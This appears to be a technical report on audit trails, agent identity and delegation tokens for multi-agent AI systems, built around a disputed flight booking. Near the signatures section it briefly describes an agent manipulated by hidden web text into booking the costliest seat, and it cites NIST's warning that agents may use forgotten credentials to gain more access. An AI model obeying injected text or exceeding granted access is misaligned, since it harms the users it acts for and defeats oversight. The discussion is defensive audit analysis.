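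The best-known account of this trade-off is Google's *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman et al., 2010), which describes a tracing system that ran on nearly all of Google's servers. In a test on a web search cluster, tracing every request increased average latency by about 16% and reduced throughput by about 1.5%. When Dapper traced one request in 1,024, both effects were within measurement error, and the first production version used that rate everywhere. If three companies each sampled independently at that rate, they would have a complete trace for about one booking in a billion.

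The Dapper team argued that a low sampling rate was enough for busy services, because a problem worth noticing would occur thousands of times. That reasoning works for an engineer looking for a slow server, but it doesn't help the customer with the business-class ticket, whose booking happened only once.

Companies can also keep different shares of traces and still get overlapping samples. In effect, each one treats part of the trace ID as a random number between 0 and 1, and keeps the trace if that number is below its own rate. If the agency keeps 10% and the airline keeps 1%, the agency will have every trace that the airline has. This only works if the IDs are random, and OpenTelemetry (2025) defined randomness requirements to match the second level of W3C's standard. However, whoever starts the trace picks the ID, so a dishonest operator could pick one that nobody will keep. It could also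 turn off the "sampled" flag, although receivers can still record the request.

With another method, tail sampling, operators choose which traces to keep after the traces are complete. They can then keep every trace that contains an error or took unusually long. This rule would not retain the flight booking, because the agency ordered a ticket and the airline sold one without any technical error.

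For an audit, operators would have to keep every trace that includes a purchase or another consequential action. This is probably more practical for agents than it was for Google's search engine. A search takes a fraction of a second, while an agent may wait several seconds for each answer from its model, so a little extra recording hardly slows it down. Storing the full text of the messages is likely to cost more than storing the spans.

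### What happens to a trace between companies?

Trace headers are not signed, so the agency could give the airline a new trace ID, and the sale would appear in a separate trace with no connection to the user. It could also copy the ID from another customer's booking, and the airline would unknowingly attach its spans to the wrong trace. A matching trace ID is a useful lead for an auditor, but proving the connection requires evidence the agency could not have made up, such as the airline's ticket number in the user's own records.

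Companies can also have legitimate reasons to break a trace. An outsider who sends millions of requests with the "sampled" flag on could overload the airline's tracing system. W3C's standard therefore allows a server at the entrance to a secure network to restart the trace with new identifiers. A careful airline would keep the old trace ID and span ID as a link in its first new span. If it discards them, nothing in its trace leads back to the agency. One proposal would add context designed for audits to the trace headers, but it too depends on companies passing that context on.

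Intermediaries can also break a trace by accident. Cloudflare's gateway, which sits between applications and model providers, can join its spans to the application's trace. According to Cloudflare's *OpenTelemetry*, the developer supplies the trace ID and parent ID in two Cloudflare-specific headers, so an agent that sends only the standard header may get a disconnected span. The sample trace ID in the same documentation isn't valid hexadecimal, because it contains letters up to "p". Neither problem is serious if a developer notices it, but an auditor would usually discover it months later.

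Traces are incomplete even within one company. *Lifting the veil on Meta's microservice architecture* (Huye, Shkuro and Sambasivan, 2023) studied requests through a system of about 18,500 services. Many branches of the traces ended early because Meta's tracing system limited how much it recorded, records went missing, or a request reached a service without instrumentation, such as a database. Meta controlled all these services and had worked on tracing for years, so three companies with different products and no common administrator would presumably do worse.

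An auditor can detect some of these losses. If the agency has a "client" span for its call to the airline and the airline has no matching "server" span, then either the airline didn't record the call, it lost or deleted the record, or the call never arrived. She can't tell which from the missing span alone, but she can ask the airline about that specific call.

### Queues, merged requests and long conversations

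A trace is a tree in which every span except the first has exactly one parent, but work passed between agents often doesn't have that shape. Suppose forty customers ask the agency for prices within a few seconds, and its agent queues the requests and sends the airline a single combined query. All forty requests caused the query, but its span can have only one parent. Sigelman and colleagues acknowledged that in Dapper, if a program handled several traced requests as a batch, only one of them would appear responsible for the work.

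OpenTelemetry handles this with span links. A link contains the trace ID and span ID of another span, possibly in a different trace, and a span can have many links. The agency's combined query could therefore have forty links, one to each customer's request. Likewise, if the agency asked three airlines for offers and combined their replies, the span in which its model chose a fare could link to all three replies.

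Links are less convenient than parents because the agency's developers usually have to decide what to link and write the code. A link also shows only that two spans are related. If the choice of fare links to the airline's reply about economy seats, the reply was probably available to the model, but it may not have affected the model's choice.

A long conversation raises a similar problem. On Monday the user might ask for a cheap flight, on Tuesday read the offers and on Wednesday approve one. Her operator could keep one trace open for all three days, but tracing products generally expect a trace to end within seconds or minutes, and most developers would start a new one for each turn. The request and the approval are then in different traces, connected only by a link or the conversation ID. According to IDM's *AI Workflows Get New Visibility from Honeycomb*, the monitoring company Honeycomb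 now shows work that spans several agents and traces in one timeline.

### Three clocks

In the booking trace, the airline's clock was fast, so the agency appears to have ordered business class before hearing that economy was full. The trace records the start of the order at 10:41:45 and the end of the airline's answer about economy seats at 10:41:47.

Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, showed how to order events without trusting any clock. He defined a relation called "happened before" with three rules:

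- If two events occur in the same process, the earlier one happened before the later one.
- The sending of a message happened before its receipt.
- If A happened before B, and B happened before C, then A happened before C.

The airline sent its answer before the agency received it, by the second rule. The agency received the answer before it ordered the ticket, by the first rule, since both events are in the agency's own sequence. The airline therefore sent its answer before the agency ordered the ticket, by the third rule, regardless of the times their clocks recorded.

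The same reasoning can correct the clocks. The agency asked at 10:41:40 and had the reply at 10:41:42, so the airline must have answered between those times. The airline recorded answering from 10:41:46 to 10:41:47, so its clock must be between five and six seconds ahead of the agency's. Dapper used these limits to deal with clock differences between Google's servers.

Lamport also described a counter that programs can use in place of a clock. Each program adds one to its counter at every event and attaches the number to each message. A program that receives a message with a higher number moves its counter past that number. If the airline sends its answer with the number 20 while the agency's counter is at 14, the agency jumps to 21, and its order for the ticket gets 22. An event always has a lower number than any event it could have influenced. But a lower number doesn't prove that one event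 could have influenced another, because unrelated events can also have different numbers. The standard trace header has no field for such a counter.

Lamport calls two events concurrent when no chain of messages connects them in either direction. Suppose the user lowers her price limit just as the agency sends its order. If neither message could have influenced the other, the messages alone cannot show which came first. The auditor can still establish whether the agency had *received* the new limit when it ordered, which is usually more useful for deciding who pays.

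All of this assumes that the agency recorded its own sequence honestly. It could move its order ahead of the airline's answer in its log, but this can sometimes be detected from its messages. If the order contains an offer number that first appeared in the airline's answer, the agency must have had the answer before it sent the order, unless it could have guessed the number.

### Channels without instrumentation

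A program produces spans only if a developer or vendor has added code to record them, called instrumentation. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) explains that instrumenting each new AI framework takes substantial engineering time. Developers have to find suitable places to record events, match the framework's operations to the conventions, test the result and maintain it as the framework changes. OpenTelemetry has been testing whether a team of agents can do much of this work, with engineers reviewing the agents' plans and code.

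Tracing now covers more systems. In October 2026, Anthropic added trace export to its Claude Platform, which lets developers send traces from its model interface and managed agents to the monitoring tools they already use (Smith, 2026, *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*). The same month, the OpenTelemetry project released version 1.0 of a tool that uses eBPF to trace running Linux programs without changes to their source code (OpenTelemetry, 2026).

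Some channels are harder to trace because they have no obvious place for a header. When an agent starts another program on the same machine, there is no web request to carry one. OpenTelemetry (2026) asked in September for help stabilising a method that passes the trace context through environment variables, which are settings that a program hands to the programs it starts. Agents can also communicate through a shared file, a calendar entry or a comment on a web page. One agent writes the text and another reads it an hour later, and the two operations end up in unrelated traces unless someone designed the file to carry a trace ID. If neither program has instrumentation, they leave no spans.

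An agent with general-purpose tools can find such channels without anyone planning them, so an operator can't instrument them all in advance. This makes an absence of records hard to interpret. As OpenTelemetry notes in a post on missing data, an empty dashboard can mean that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. In the flight booking, if the agency's trace went straight from the user's request to the purchase, the auditor could not tell from the trace whether the agency's agent never asked about economy seats or asked through a channel that nobody was recording.

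## How can a record show which agent acted?

The airline's log lists the business-class order under account 7, which belongs to the booking agency. Suppose the agency runs 200 agents that all use the same password for the airline's system. Every order then comes from account 7, so the airline can't tell which agent placed it, however good its logs are. The agency may not know either, if its own logs record only the account.

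Agents share accounts mostly because it saves time. A developer can copy an existing API key into a settings file in a minute, while a new account may need approval from a security team. In its August post, NIST says that people commonly give agents their personal and work credentials, and that keys are often stored unprotected in configuration files and logs. Agents on a laptop often run under their user's account, so the records attribute the agents' actions to the user.

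A shared key also limits what the agency can do after a mistake. If one agent keeps buying business-class tickets, the agency can't cancel the shared key without stopping the other 199 agents.

NIST gives no figure for how often this happens. Most surveys on the question come from companies that sell identity products and benefit from an alarming answer. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys that counted over 97 million monthly downloads of MCP's development kits in early 2026. That figure is more neutral, but it measures only how much agent software is in circulation, not how the resulting agents log in.

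NIST proposes giving every agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it. Within one company, this is an old problem, and existing tools solve most of it.

### A certificate for each running program

SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is an open standard for identifying running programs, which it calls workloads. A SPIFFE identifier looks like a web address, such as `spiffe://agency.example/booking/agent-42`. Here `agency.example` is the trust domain and `booking/agent-42` is the program's name within it. An auditor who finds this identifier in the airline's log knows whose agent-42 it was.

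The program still has to show that it is entitled to the name, and a password could have been copied. SPIRE, the software that Booth and colleagues list alongside SPIFFE as one way to identify agents, checks the program from the outside:

1. An administrator at the agency registers which program should get which identifier. The entry might assign agent-42's identifier to a certain program file running under a certain system account.
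2. A helper program on each machine proves to a central server which machine it is running on, for example with a signed document from the cloud provider.
3. When the agent starts, it asks the helper for its identity. The helper finds out from the operating system which process is asking, and looks up properties such as its system account or the hash of its program file.
4. If the properties match the entry, the central server signs a certificate that binds the identifier to a public key. The helper gives the agent this certificate and the matching private key.

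By default the certificate lasts for an hour, and the helper renews it automatically. A thief who copies the key can use it for an hour at most, while a stolen API key might work for years. But Agent-42 will go through more than a hundred certificates in a week, and an auditor can check the one from 10:41 only if somebody has archived it.

The airline can check the certificate only if it has the public keys of the agency's certificate server. The two companies can exchange these keys in advance, which is reasonable for regular business partners but not for agents that have never dealt with each other.

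Programs usually use SPIFFE certificates to protect a connection. They present their certificates to each other when they connect, then encrypt everything they send. RFC 9421, the IETF's standard for signing web messages, explains that this protection covers only a single connection, while a request may pass through several. If the airline's gateway ends the agency's connection and opens a new one to the reservations server, the server has to rely on the gateway to identify the caller.

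A secure connection also doesn't let the airline prove to an outsider, such as a court, what the agency ordered. The two ends of an encrypted connection share the keys that protect their messages, so the airline could have written the agency's messages itself. For proof, the airline needs the agency's signature on the order.

The IETF's Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) group is drafting standards for this situation. Kühlewind and Birkholz build their audit architecture on the group's work and treat an agent as a kind of workload. The agent generates its own key and keeps it, and an authority in its trust domain issues a short-lived credential bound to that key. The agent can then sign each request with the key and attach the credential. Someone who steals the credential can't use it without the key. Kühlewind and Birkholz also want an agent that signs its own records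 to use this key, never a long-lived key that several programs share.

One proposal is to include a label in the credential that identifies the program as an AI agent. The airline could then distinguish an order by agent-42 from one that a clerk typed into the agency's ordinary booking software. Nobody has settled the list of labels yet, and the airline would still have to trust the agency to label its programs truthfully.

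### Directories, agent cards and decentralised identifiers

Some vendors now add agents to the directories that large companies keep of their employees' accounts. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, for example, gives each agent its own entry in the directory that many companies use for staff logins. The entry can name a sponsor, a human who is responsible for the agent. This may be the most useful field for an internal investigator, since it identifies someone to ask about the agent.

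Agents with separate log entries may be less separate than they appear. In Microsoft's published design, agents created from the same template obtain access through the template's credentials. Software that holds those credentials can therefore request access as any of these agents, and the log will show whichever agent it selected.

A directory also helps the agency more than the airline, which can't look anything up in it. The directory lists only agents that somebody registered, and NIST points out that agents running on employees' own machines are hard to manage centrally. Booth and colleagues mention SCIM, a standard for creating and removing accounts across many systems. It could remove all of an agent's accounts on those systems when the company retires the agent. That is good for security, but an auditor may need the agent's directory entry a year later, so the agency should archive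 the entry before deleting it.

The A2A protocol's agent cards are public, so they can help operators who don't know each other. If an operator signs its card, a later change to the listed skills or address breaks the signature. If the user's operator had saved the airline's signed card, the airline couldn't deny having published it, provided the key could be shown to be the airline's.

Zou and colleagues describe the contents of A2A cards as self-declared. A signature on a card shows who made a claim, such as that fares are refundable, but not whether the claim is true. The signature also covers only the card. The agent's messages may be unsigned, so a signed card can't show which agent sent an order.

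Decentralised identifiers (DIDs), which the W3C standardised, let an organisation or a program create its own identifier. In one common kind, `did:web`, an agency with the identifier `did:web:agency.example` lists its current public keys in a file on its website. Other kinds store the keys on a blockchain or derive the identifier from the key. Anybody can create any number of DIDs, so a DID on its own may show only that today's agent holds the same key as last week's.

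Verifiable credentials can describe who holds an identifier. They are signed statements about the holder, such as a travel association's statement that a certain decentralised identifier (DID) belongs to a licensed agency. An airline can check the association's signature without contacting the association. It still has to decide whether to trust the association, so the system is not fully decentralised.

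InterSAGE, the design by Zou and colleagues, uses both. They object that a SPIFFE certificate binds a key only to a running workload. Their agent identity card would bind it to the developer, the code package, the operator and the deployment context, with a separate signature for each. An attacker who took over the operator's systems could not then pass the agent off as another developer's product. The separate signatures would also help an auditor, because any of the four could be the source of a fault. But Zou and colleagues are proposing their own system, and they leave benchmarks and deployment experience to later papers. Their previous design used a blockchain, and they concede that its delays and transaction fees limited where it could be used.

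### One signed order

Suppose the agency's agent signs its "issue_ticket" request to the airline under RFC 9421. Its software first puts together a short text from selected parts of the request. Slightly simplified and with shortened hashes, the text looks like this:

```
"@method": POST
"@authority": agents.airline.example
"@path": /mcp
"content-digest": sha-256=:Zk3v...=:
"signature-agent": "https://agency.example"
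"@signature-params": ("@method" "@authority" "@path"
  "content-digest" "signature-agent");created=1789468905;
  expires=1789468965;keyid="p4Xw...";tag="web-bot-auth"
```

As the website Token Protocol Explorer explains, each covered part gets one line, and the last line always lists the parts and the settings. (That line is broken here only to fit the page.) The agent signs this text with its private key, then adds two headers to the request, one with the contents of the last line and one with the signature. The airline's server rebuilds the text from the request it received and checks the signature against it.

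The first three lines show that this was a request to the airline's tool server, and they would be the same for a price search and a purchase. The fare class is in the body, the part of the request after the headers. RFC 9421 doesn't cover the body directly, so the agent puts a hash of it in the "content-digest" header and signs that header. The airline has to recompute the hash as well as check the signature, because somebody along the route could change "economy" to "business" in the body and the signature would still be valid.

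The numbers after "created" and "expires" are times in seconds since 1970, equivalent to 10:41:45 and 10:42:45 UTC on 15 September 2026. The agent's software supplies both times. The standard describes them as asserted by the signer, so they are no more reliable than any other time stamp from the agency.

Under RFC 9421, a gateway can reorder headers, add its own or switch to a newer version of HTTP without breaking the signature. If it rewrites a part that the signature covers, such as the host name, the check fails unless the airline's server has the original value.

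The "web-bot-auth" tag refers to Web Bot Auth, an IETF effort to let automated programs identify themselves to websites. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a September draft from employees of Cloudflare and Google, specifies how a website finds the right key. The "signature-agent" line gives the address of the agency's site, where a directory at a fixed location lists the agency's public keys. The airline downloads the directory and looks for the key whose hash matches the "keyid" value, so the two companies need no prior contact.

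Web Bot Auth mainly helps websites decide which automated visitors to let in, so its minimum requirements are too weak for a refund dispute. According to TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, the draft's June version required a signature to cover only the destination, the signature's creation and expiry times, the key's hash and the tag. Covering the method, path and body hash was optional. A minimal signature would prove that the agency's software prepared a request to the airline, but not that it ordered business class. An airline that wants evidence of orders should reject any order whose signature doesn't cover the body hash.

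The shared-account problem can also recur here if the agency signs for all 200 agents with one key, because the signature then identifies only the agency. The agency could publish a key for each agent, but if each key lasted an hour, its directory would need 4,800 new keys a day. WIMSE's approach is probably better for this purpose, because each request carries its own credential and the airline needs only the key of the authority that issued it.

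### Checking the signature years later

Most software checks a signature when a request arrives and then discards it. For an audit, the airline has to keep enough for somebody else to repeat the check:

| What to keep | Why |
|---|---|
| The body, byte for byte | Saving the same order with different spacing would change its hash |
| The covered parts and both signature headers | The auditor needs them to rebuild the signed text |
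| The public key, and any certificate or credential that came with it | The agency will replace its keys and may remove old ones from its directory |
| Independent evidence that the key was the agency's on that day | The airline could otherwise create a key, sign an order with it and blame the agency |
| An independent time stamp | Someone who steals the key next year could put this year's date on an order |

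Companies are most likely to miss the last two rows. A third party has to store the airline's copy of the agency's key directory, or at least its hash, before there is a dispute, because a copy held only by the airline isn't enough. The expiry time only tells the airline when to stop accepting the request, so the signature can still be checked mathematically afterwards.

Auditors should also look at the type of signature. RFC 9421 uses "signature" for both a signature made with a private key and a code computed from a secret that both sides share. With a shared secret, the airline can check that the order came from the agency, but it can't prove this to anyone else because it could have computed the code itself.

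The standard can protect the agency too. The airline can sign its response so that the signature also covers parts of the request, such as the body hash. The agency then has a receipt for this exact order.

### What does a valid signature prove?

The airline's check proves only that something with access to a particular private key signed exactly these lines. If those lines include the body hash and it matches the body, the signature also covers this order. If independent evidence ties the key to the agency, the airline can show that the agency's key signed an order, addressed to the airline, for a non-cancellable business-class seat. The agency can then no longer claim that it ordered economy, unless it can plausibly argue that someone stole the key. Showing whether the user had allowed the purchase is a separate matter that depends on the tokens that pass authority from one agent to the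 next.

A signature usually doesn't show which copy of an agent acted, or which prompt and model it used. SPIRE checks properties of the running program, and these may stay the same even when the agent's behaviour changes completely. The agency could change its instructions from "find the cheapest fare" to "prefer fares with a high commission", or its model provider could release a new version of the model, and agent-42 would still get a certificate in the same name. Identical copies of a program usually share an identifier, and one process can serve forty customers. To identify the copy, prompt and model, the auditor needs the agency's own records or hardware evidence of what was running.

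In February, Booth and colleagues asked, but did not answer, what information an agent's identity must include, whether it should last for one task or be permanent, and whether to tie it to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries. For auditing, an agent should probably have both a permanent name and a new identifier for each task, so that an investigator can search by either.

*An auditor can't tell from a valid signature whether someone manipulated the agent.* Suppose the agency's agent read a web page with hidden text telling agents to book the most expensive seat. It would sign the order with its genuine key, and every check would succeed. The airline could rely on that order, and the agency would have a hard time disowning it. NIST also warns that agents may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access. A signature made with such a credential would be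 valid but identify the wrong agent.

The agency can also sign whatever it likes, because it runs the server that issues its agents' certificates. A clerk could order the ticket and sign as agent-42. Special hardware can stop people from copying a key, but it can't stop the hardware's owner from using the key. InterSAGE would keep the agent's key in the protected core of the operating system. This is a sensible defence against a misbehaving agent, but the operator normally administers the operating system and so could still use the key.

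The airline can use the signed order to show what the agency asked for, and it hardly matters to the airline whether a clerk or an AI agent placed it. But if the agency wants to blame the supplier of its agent software, it can't rely on the signature, because its own staff could have produced it.

The user also needs to know whom to sue. A signature leads to a key, and the key may lead to a website such as agency.example, but someone can control a web address without having a registered company. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a file in which an operator describes its agent's identity, purpose and keys. Each operator publishes its own file, so a fraudulent agency could enter any company name.

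Connecting a key to a legal person requires a registry that checks documents before it lists anyone. European payment companies have something like this. Under the rules that accompany PSD2, they identify themselves to banks with certificates that contain their registered name and authorisation number, which approved issuers verify first. Booking agents have no equivalent that works across industries. An airline with a signed contract and an account for each agency may not need one, but the user has no contract with the airline's software suppliers or other companies further along the chain.

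A consumer's agent is probably the hardest to identify. NIST notes that companies have little control over the identities of these agents, and can struggle to tell an agent from a human who logs in with the same password. The FIDO Alliance, which develops standards for logging in without passwords, is looking at credentials that tie an agent to its user, but NIST says this work is in its early phases.

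### NIST's work on agent identity

The concept paper by Booth and colleagues proposed that the NCCoE use commercial products to build working examples for company agents that help with office work, security or software development. It drew on existing standards, including SPIFFE and the OAuth standard for access tokens. NIST accepted comments from 5 February to 2 April 2026 and received more than 600 responses.

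No working example has followed yet. NIST published its post on shared credentials in August, and in September it completed its guidelines for protecting access tokens against theft and misuse (NIST, 2026). On 27 October it published ten design principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles treat each agent as an accountable identity, separate from its user and traceable to whoever launched it. They also call for a tamper-evident record of each agent's actions, which the agent cannot alter.

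The principles cover consumer agents as well as company ones, so they are more relevant to the flight booking than the concept paper was. According to Biometric Update, NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet fully satisfy all ten. NIST plans to test the principles in demonstrations and then publish a practice guide with example designs.

The NCCoE has released a summary of the comments, but its project page still lists the project description as a future step. The notice for a conference session on 10 November, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), also calls the project "planned".

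## How can a record show on whose authority the agent acted?

A signed order proves that the request for a business-class seat was signed with the agency's key, but the user's refund depends on whether she had permitted the purchase. Companies usually handle this kind of permission with OAuth, the standard behind prompts such as "Allow this app to see your calendar?" When the user agrees, the app gets an access token and never needs her password.

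This works well for one user, one app and one service. In the flight booking, however, the permission has to pass from the user to her own agent, then to the agency's agent, then to the airline. Each of the three companies may run its own authorisation server.

### Impersonation and delegation

A program can trade a token it holds for one that the next service will accept. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), which the IETF published as standard RFC 8693 in 2020, defines how this works. The program sends an authorisation server a subject token, which identifies the person it is working for. It can add an actor token, which identifies the program that will use the new token.

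If the program sends only a subject token, the result is impersonation. The new token names only the user, so the service that receives it can't tell the program from the user. If the user's agent bought a ticket this way, the airline's log would show that she bought it herself, and the airline could reasonably refuse a refund. The authorisation server might detect that an agent asked for the token, but the standard doesn't require it to.

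With both tokens, the server can record delegation. The new token still names the user, and an "act" claim (a named value in the token) names the agent acting for her. But the server's policy determines whether it includes "act", so if the claim is missing, an auditor can't assume that the user acted without an agent.

A delegation token for the booking could look like this, with the signature left out:

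```
{
  "iss": "https://login.airline.example",
  "aud": "https://agents.airline.example",
  "exp": 1789468965,
  "sub": "user-123",
  "scope": "tickets.buy",
  "act": {
    "iss": "https://login.agency.example",
    "sub": "spiffe://agency.example/booking/agent-42",
    "act": {
      "iss": "https://login.assistant.example",
      "sub": "spiffe://assistant.example/agent-7"
    }
  }
}
```

The first three lines give the server that issued the token, the service that should accept it, and the expiry time, 10:42:45. The user is the subject, and the scope lets the holder buy tickets. The outer "act" names the current actor, agent-42 at the agency. The inner "act" names an earlier actor, the user's own agent-7. An auditor who reads the delegation chain from the inside out can therefore see that the user authorised agent-7, which passed the authority to agent-42.

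When the airline decides whether to allow the order, the standard lets it consider only the top-level claims and the current actor. Earlier actors in this chain are "informational only". The airline can refuse the order because of agent-42, the current actor, but not because agent-7 appears earlier in the chain, even if it has heard that agent-7 was hijacked.

*For an auditor, this makes the earlier actors the least tested part of the token.* If the token named the wrong current actor, the airline would probably refuse orders and somebody would fix the error. Naming the wrong earlier actor causes no failure, so that error could remain for months. The inner "act" is still a useful lead, because without it the airline might not know that agent-7's operator was involved.

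The chain contains only identities. According to Jones and colleagues, claims such as expiry times have no meaning inside "act", so the token doesn't show when agent-7 handed over to agent-42 or what limits applied at that step. If the user had allowed agent-7 to buy only economy seats, the final token would still show just "tickets.buy". The standard also doesn't specify whether an agent that exchanges tokens twice should appear twice, so an auditor can't assume that each layer is a different agent.

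Another claim, "may_act", can provide evidence from before the purchase. It goes in the user's original token and names a party that may act for her. If her token named agent-7, she would find it hard to argue that agent-7 had no authority to book flights. But the program sends this token to an authorisation server, not the airline, so the airline won't have a copy.

Two drafts try to make delegation chains more dependable. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, object that RFC 8693 permits nested actors without common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing and validating the chain. They define six profiles, some of which disclose only part of the chain. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, addresses the lack of a consistent way to represent an actor, and to indicate what type of entity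 it is, across different types of token.

### Transaction tokens inside one company

Once the order reaches the airline, it may pass through separate programs for prices, payment and ticketing. If the airline's gateway forwarded the agency's access token to all of them, an attacker who took over any one program could steal the token and reuse it. In *Transaction Tokens*, Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026) propose that the gateway exchange the access token for a signed token that describes a single transaction and expires within minutes. Each program then passes this new token on unchanged.

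In their example, a customer buys shares. The scope is "trade.stocks", and a separate field specifies a purchase of 100 Microsoft shares. For the flight, that field could contain the passenger, the fare class and whether the ticket is refundable. An auditor would learn much more from this than from "tickets.buy", because it connects the permission to one purchase. The token also has a transaction ID. If the programs log it, an investigator can find everything that happened to the order inside the airline, including failed attempts.

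The user's name in a transaction token doesn't prove that the user asked for anything. A program without an incoming token, such as one that runs a scheduled task, can request a transaction token by naming the user in a statement that it signs itself, or even in an unsigned one. The token service decides whether to accept the statement. The auditor therefore has to find out what the program presented to get the token.

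The draft also forbids programs from logging complete transaction tokens, because a thief could replay a logged token and the token may contain personal data. A program may log a hash of the token, or its contents without the signature. Anyone who can edit the log can change the unsigned contents, and the hash is useful only if the token service kept something to compare it with. The tokens expire within minutes, so replay of old tokens is not much of a threat. For purchases, a restricted archive of complete tokens would probably be worth the remaining privacy risk, but the draft makes no exception for one.

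Transaction tokens weren't designed specifically for AI agents. Their required fields identify the subject and the program that requested the token, which here would be the airline's gateway. The airline could also include agent-42 in the token, but doesn't have to. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes one field for the agent that performs the action and another for the person or system that started it. The May version clarifies that the extension needs no new type of token.

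### Identity chaining between companies

The airline must not accept a transaction token from another trust domain, so the agency needs a different way to pass on the user's permission. Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, combine token exchange with an older OAuth feature:

1. Agent-42 asks the agency's authorisation server for a grant, which is a signed statement addressed to the airline's authorisation server.
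2. The agency's server checks agent-42's existing token and signs a grant that names the user.
3. Agent-42 presents the grant to the airline's server.
4. The airline's server checks the signature with the agency's public key, then issues its own access token for the order.

The user's agent and the agency would have gone through the same steps earlier, at the boundary between their two companies. As with SPIFFE certificates, each pair of companies usually has to exchange public keys beforehand.

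At each border, both servers can add, change or remove claims, often for good reasons. The same person may be "johndoe" at one company and "doe.john" at the next. In an example by Schwenkschuster and colleagues, a bank sends a payment company the customer's transaction limit but removes the detail that she has a premium account.

This flexibility makes an auditor's job harder. If the agency's server removed an "economy only" claim, the airline would still receive a valid grant. To discover the removal, the auditor would have to compare the token the agency received with the grant it issued. The agency has both, but the user's operator has at most the token, and the airline has only the grant.

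The airline may also receive nothing signed by the user or her operator, since the agency signs the grant and the airline signs the access token. The airline should keep the grant as well as the token, because a token it signed itself is poor evidence against anyone else. Even the grant only shows that the agency claimed to act for this user. A dishonest agency could sign a grant for a customer who had never contacted it.

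Of these specifications, only token exchange is a published standard:

| Specification | Status |
|---|---|
| Token exchange (Jones and colleagues) | Published as RFC 8693 |
| Identity chaining (Schwenkschuster and colleagues) | Version 17, July 2026; in the queue for publication as a proposed standard |
| Transaction tokens (Tulshibagwale and colleagues) | Version 11, July 2026; the working group has reached consensus and plans to submit it for approval in December |
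| Transaction tokens for agents (Raut) | Individual draft, May 2026 |
| Actor chains (Prasad and colleagues) | Individual draft, June 2026 |
| Actor profile (McGuinness) | Individual draft, April 2026 |

An individual draft has no endorsement from the IETF, and many never get one.

### Tokens that any holder can narrow

To pass on less authority than it has, an agent using token exchange must ask a server for a new token. Some other tokens let the holder add limits without asking anyone. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues at Google introduced the best-known design in *Macaroons* (2014).

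Imagine that the user has a frequent-flyer account, and that the airline gives her agent a macaroon for buying tickets with it. The airline has a secret key *k*. It computes a code from *k* and the macaroon's identifier with HMAC, a hash function that also takes a key. Each new limit then uses the previous code as its key:

```
s0 = HMAC(k,  "account 5512, buy tickets")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "fare class = economy")
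s2 = HMAC(s1, "price <= 250 euros")
```

The airline gives the user's agent the identifier and s0. Her agent adds the two limits, computes s2, and sends the agency the identifier, the limits and s2, but not s0 or s1. The agency can add a third limit in the same way. It can't remove the price limit, because it would need s1, which it can't work out from s2. When the order arrives, the airline starts from *k*, repeats the calculation and compares the results. It then checks the order against every limit, so it would refuse a business-class seat.

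This would have prevented the dispute, provided the agency had no other way to buy the ticket. If it had its own account with the airline, it could have ignored the macaroon and ordered through that account.

Macaroons are less useful after the event. Like any code computed from a secret key, a macaroon proves nothing to a court, because the airline could have made it. It also doesn't show who added each limit. Biscuit, a later open-source design, solves the first problem with public-key signatures. Each part of a Biscuit token contains the public key for checking the next part, so anybody who has the issuer's public key can check the whole token. But the keys for the added parts are normally temporary, so an auditor can see that somebody set a limit of 250 euros without knowing whether it was the user's agent or the agency.

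### Permission and intent

The user asked for a cheap ticket, but the scope "tickets.buy" also covers the business-class ticket she got. No program checked the order against her request, so this could happen even if every token in the chain was genuine and every server followed its rules.

Kühlewind and Birkholz would require the user to state her intent in a form that others can verify, such as a prompt, an approval or a signed grant. But if she asks for a cheap flight, someone has to turn "cheap" into a rule that a server can enforce, and any rule will be a bit wrong. A 250-euro limit would permit a 240-euro flight with two stopovers but forbid a 260-euro direct flight that she would have gladly taken.

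*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding two tokens to the usual one that identifies a user. One describes the agent, and the other records that the user authorised this agent and under what limits. People could also set limits in ordinary language, which software would translate into access rules that the user and others can inspect. This makes sense because a service can reliably enforce a structured rule but not a sentence. But a language model would probably do the translating, and it could set a limit the user didn't intend, for example by turning "cheap" into "under 1,000 euros".

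The OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online login, also recommended delegation over impersonation in its 2025 paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI*. The foundation considers existing standards adequate for simple cases within one trust domain, but much weaker when agents cross between companies, work while the user is away, or delegate to further agents. It warns of consent fatigue, in which people who see too many permission requests approve them without reading.

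Payment companies have a strong reason to record intent, because they have to decide who bears the loss when a customer disputes a charge. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 with more than 60 other companies. It works with A2A and MCP, and its main records are "mandates", which are signed statements about a purchase. The first version had three kinds:

- A *cart mandate* is for a user who is present. The merchant signs the exact items and price, and the user then signs her approval of them.
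- An *intent mandate* is for a user who is away. She signs her conditions in advance, and her agent shops within them.
- A *payment mandate* tells the card network and the bank that an agent took part in the purchase and whether the user was present.

The intent mandate included a plain-language description of what the user wanted, an expiry time and a field for whether the purchase had to be refundable. If the user in this case had signed a mandate requiring a refundable ticket, she could show that the non-cancellable one violated it, without arguing about what "cheap" means.

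How the ticket compares with the different records depends on what somebody wrote down:

| Record | What it contains | Does the ticket contradict it? |
|---|---|---|
| The user's message | "Book me a cheap flight" | Yes, on any ordinary reading |
| The access token | Scope "tickets.buy" | No |
| A narrowed macaroon | Economy, up to 250 euros | Yes, and the airline should have refused the order |
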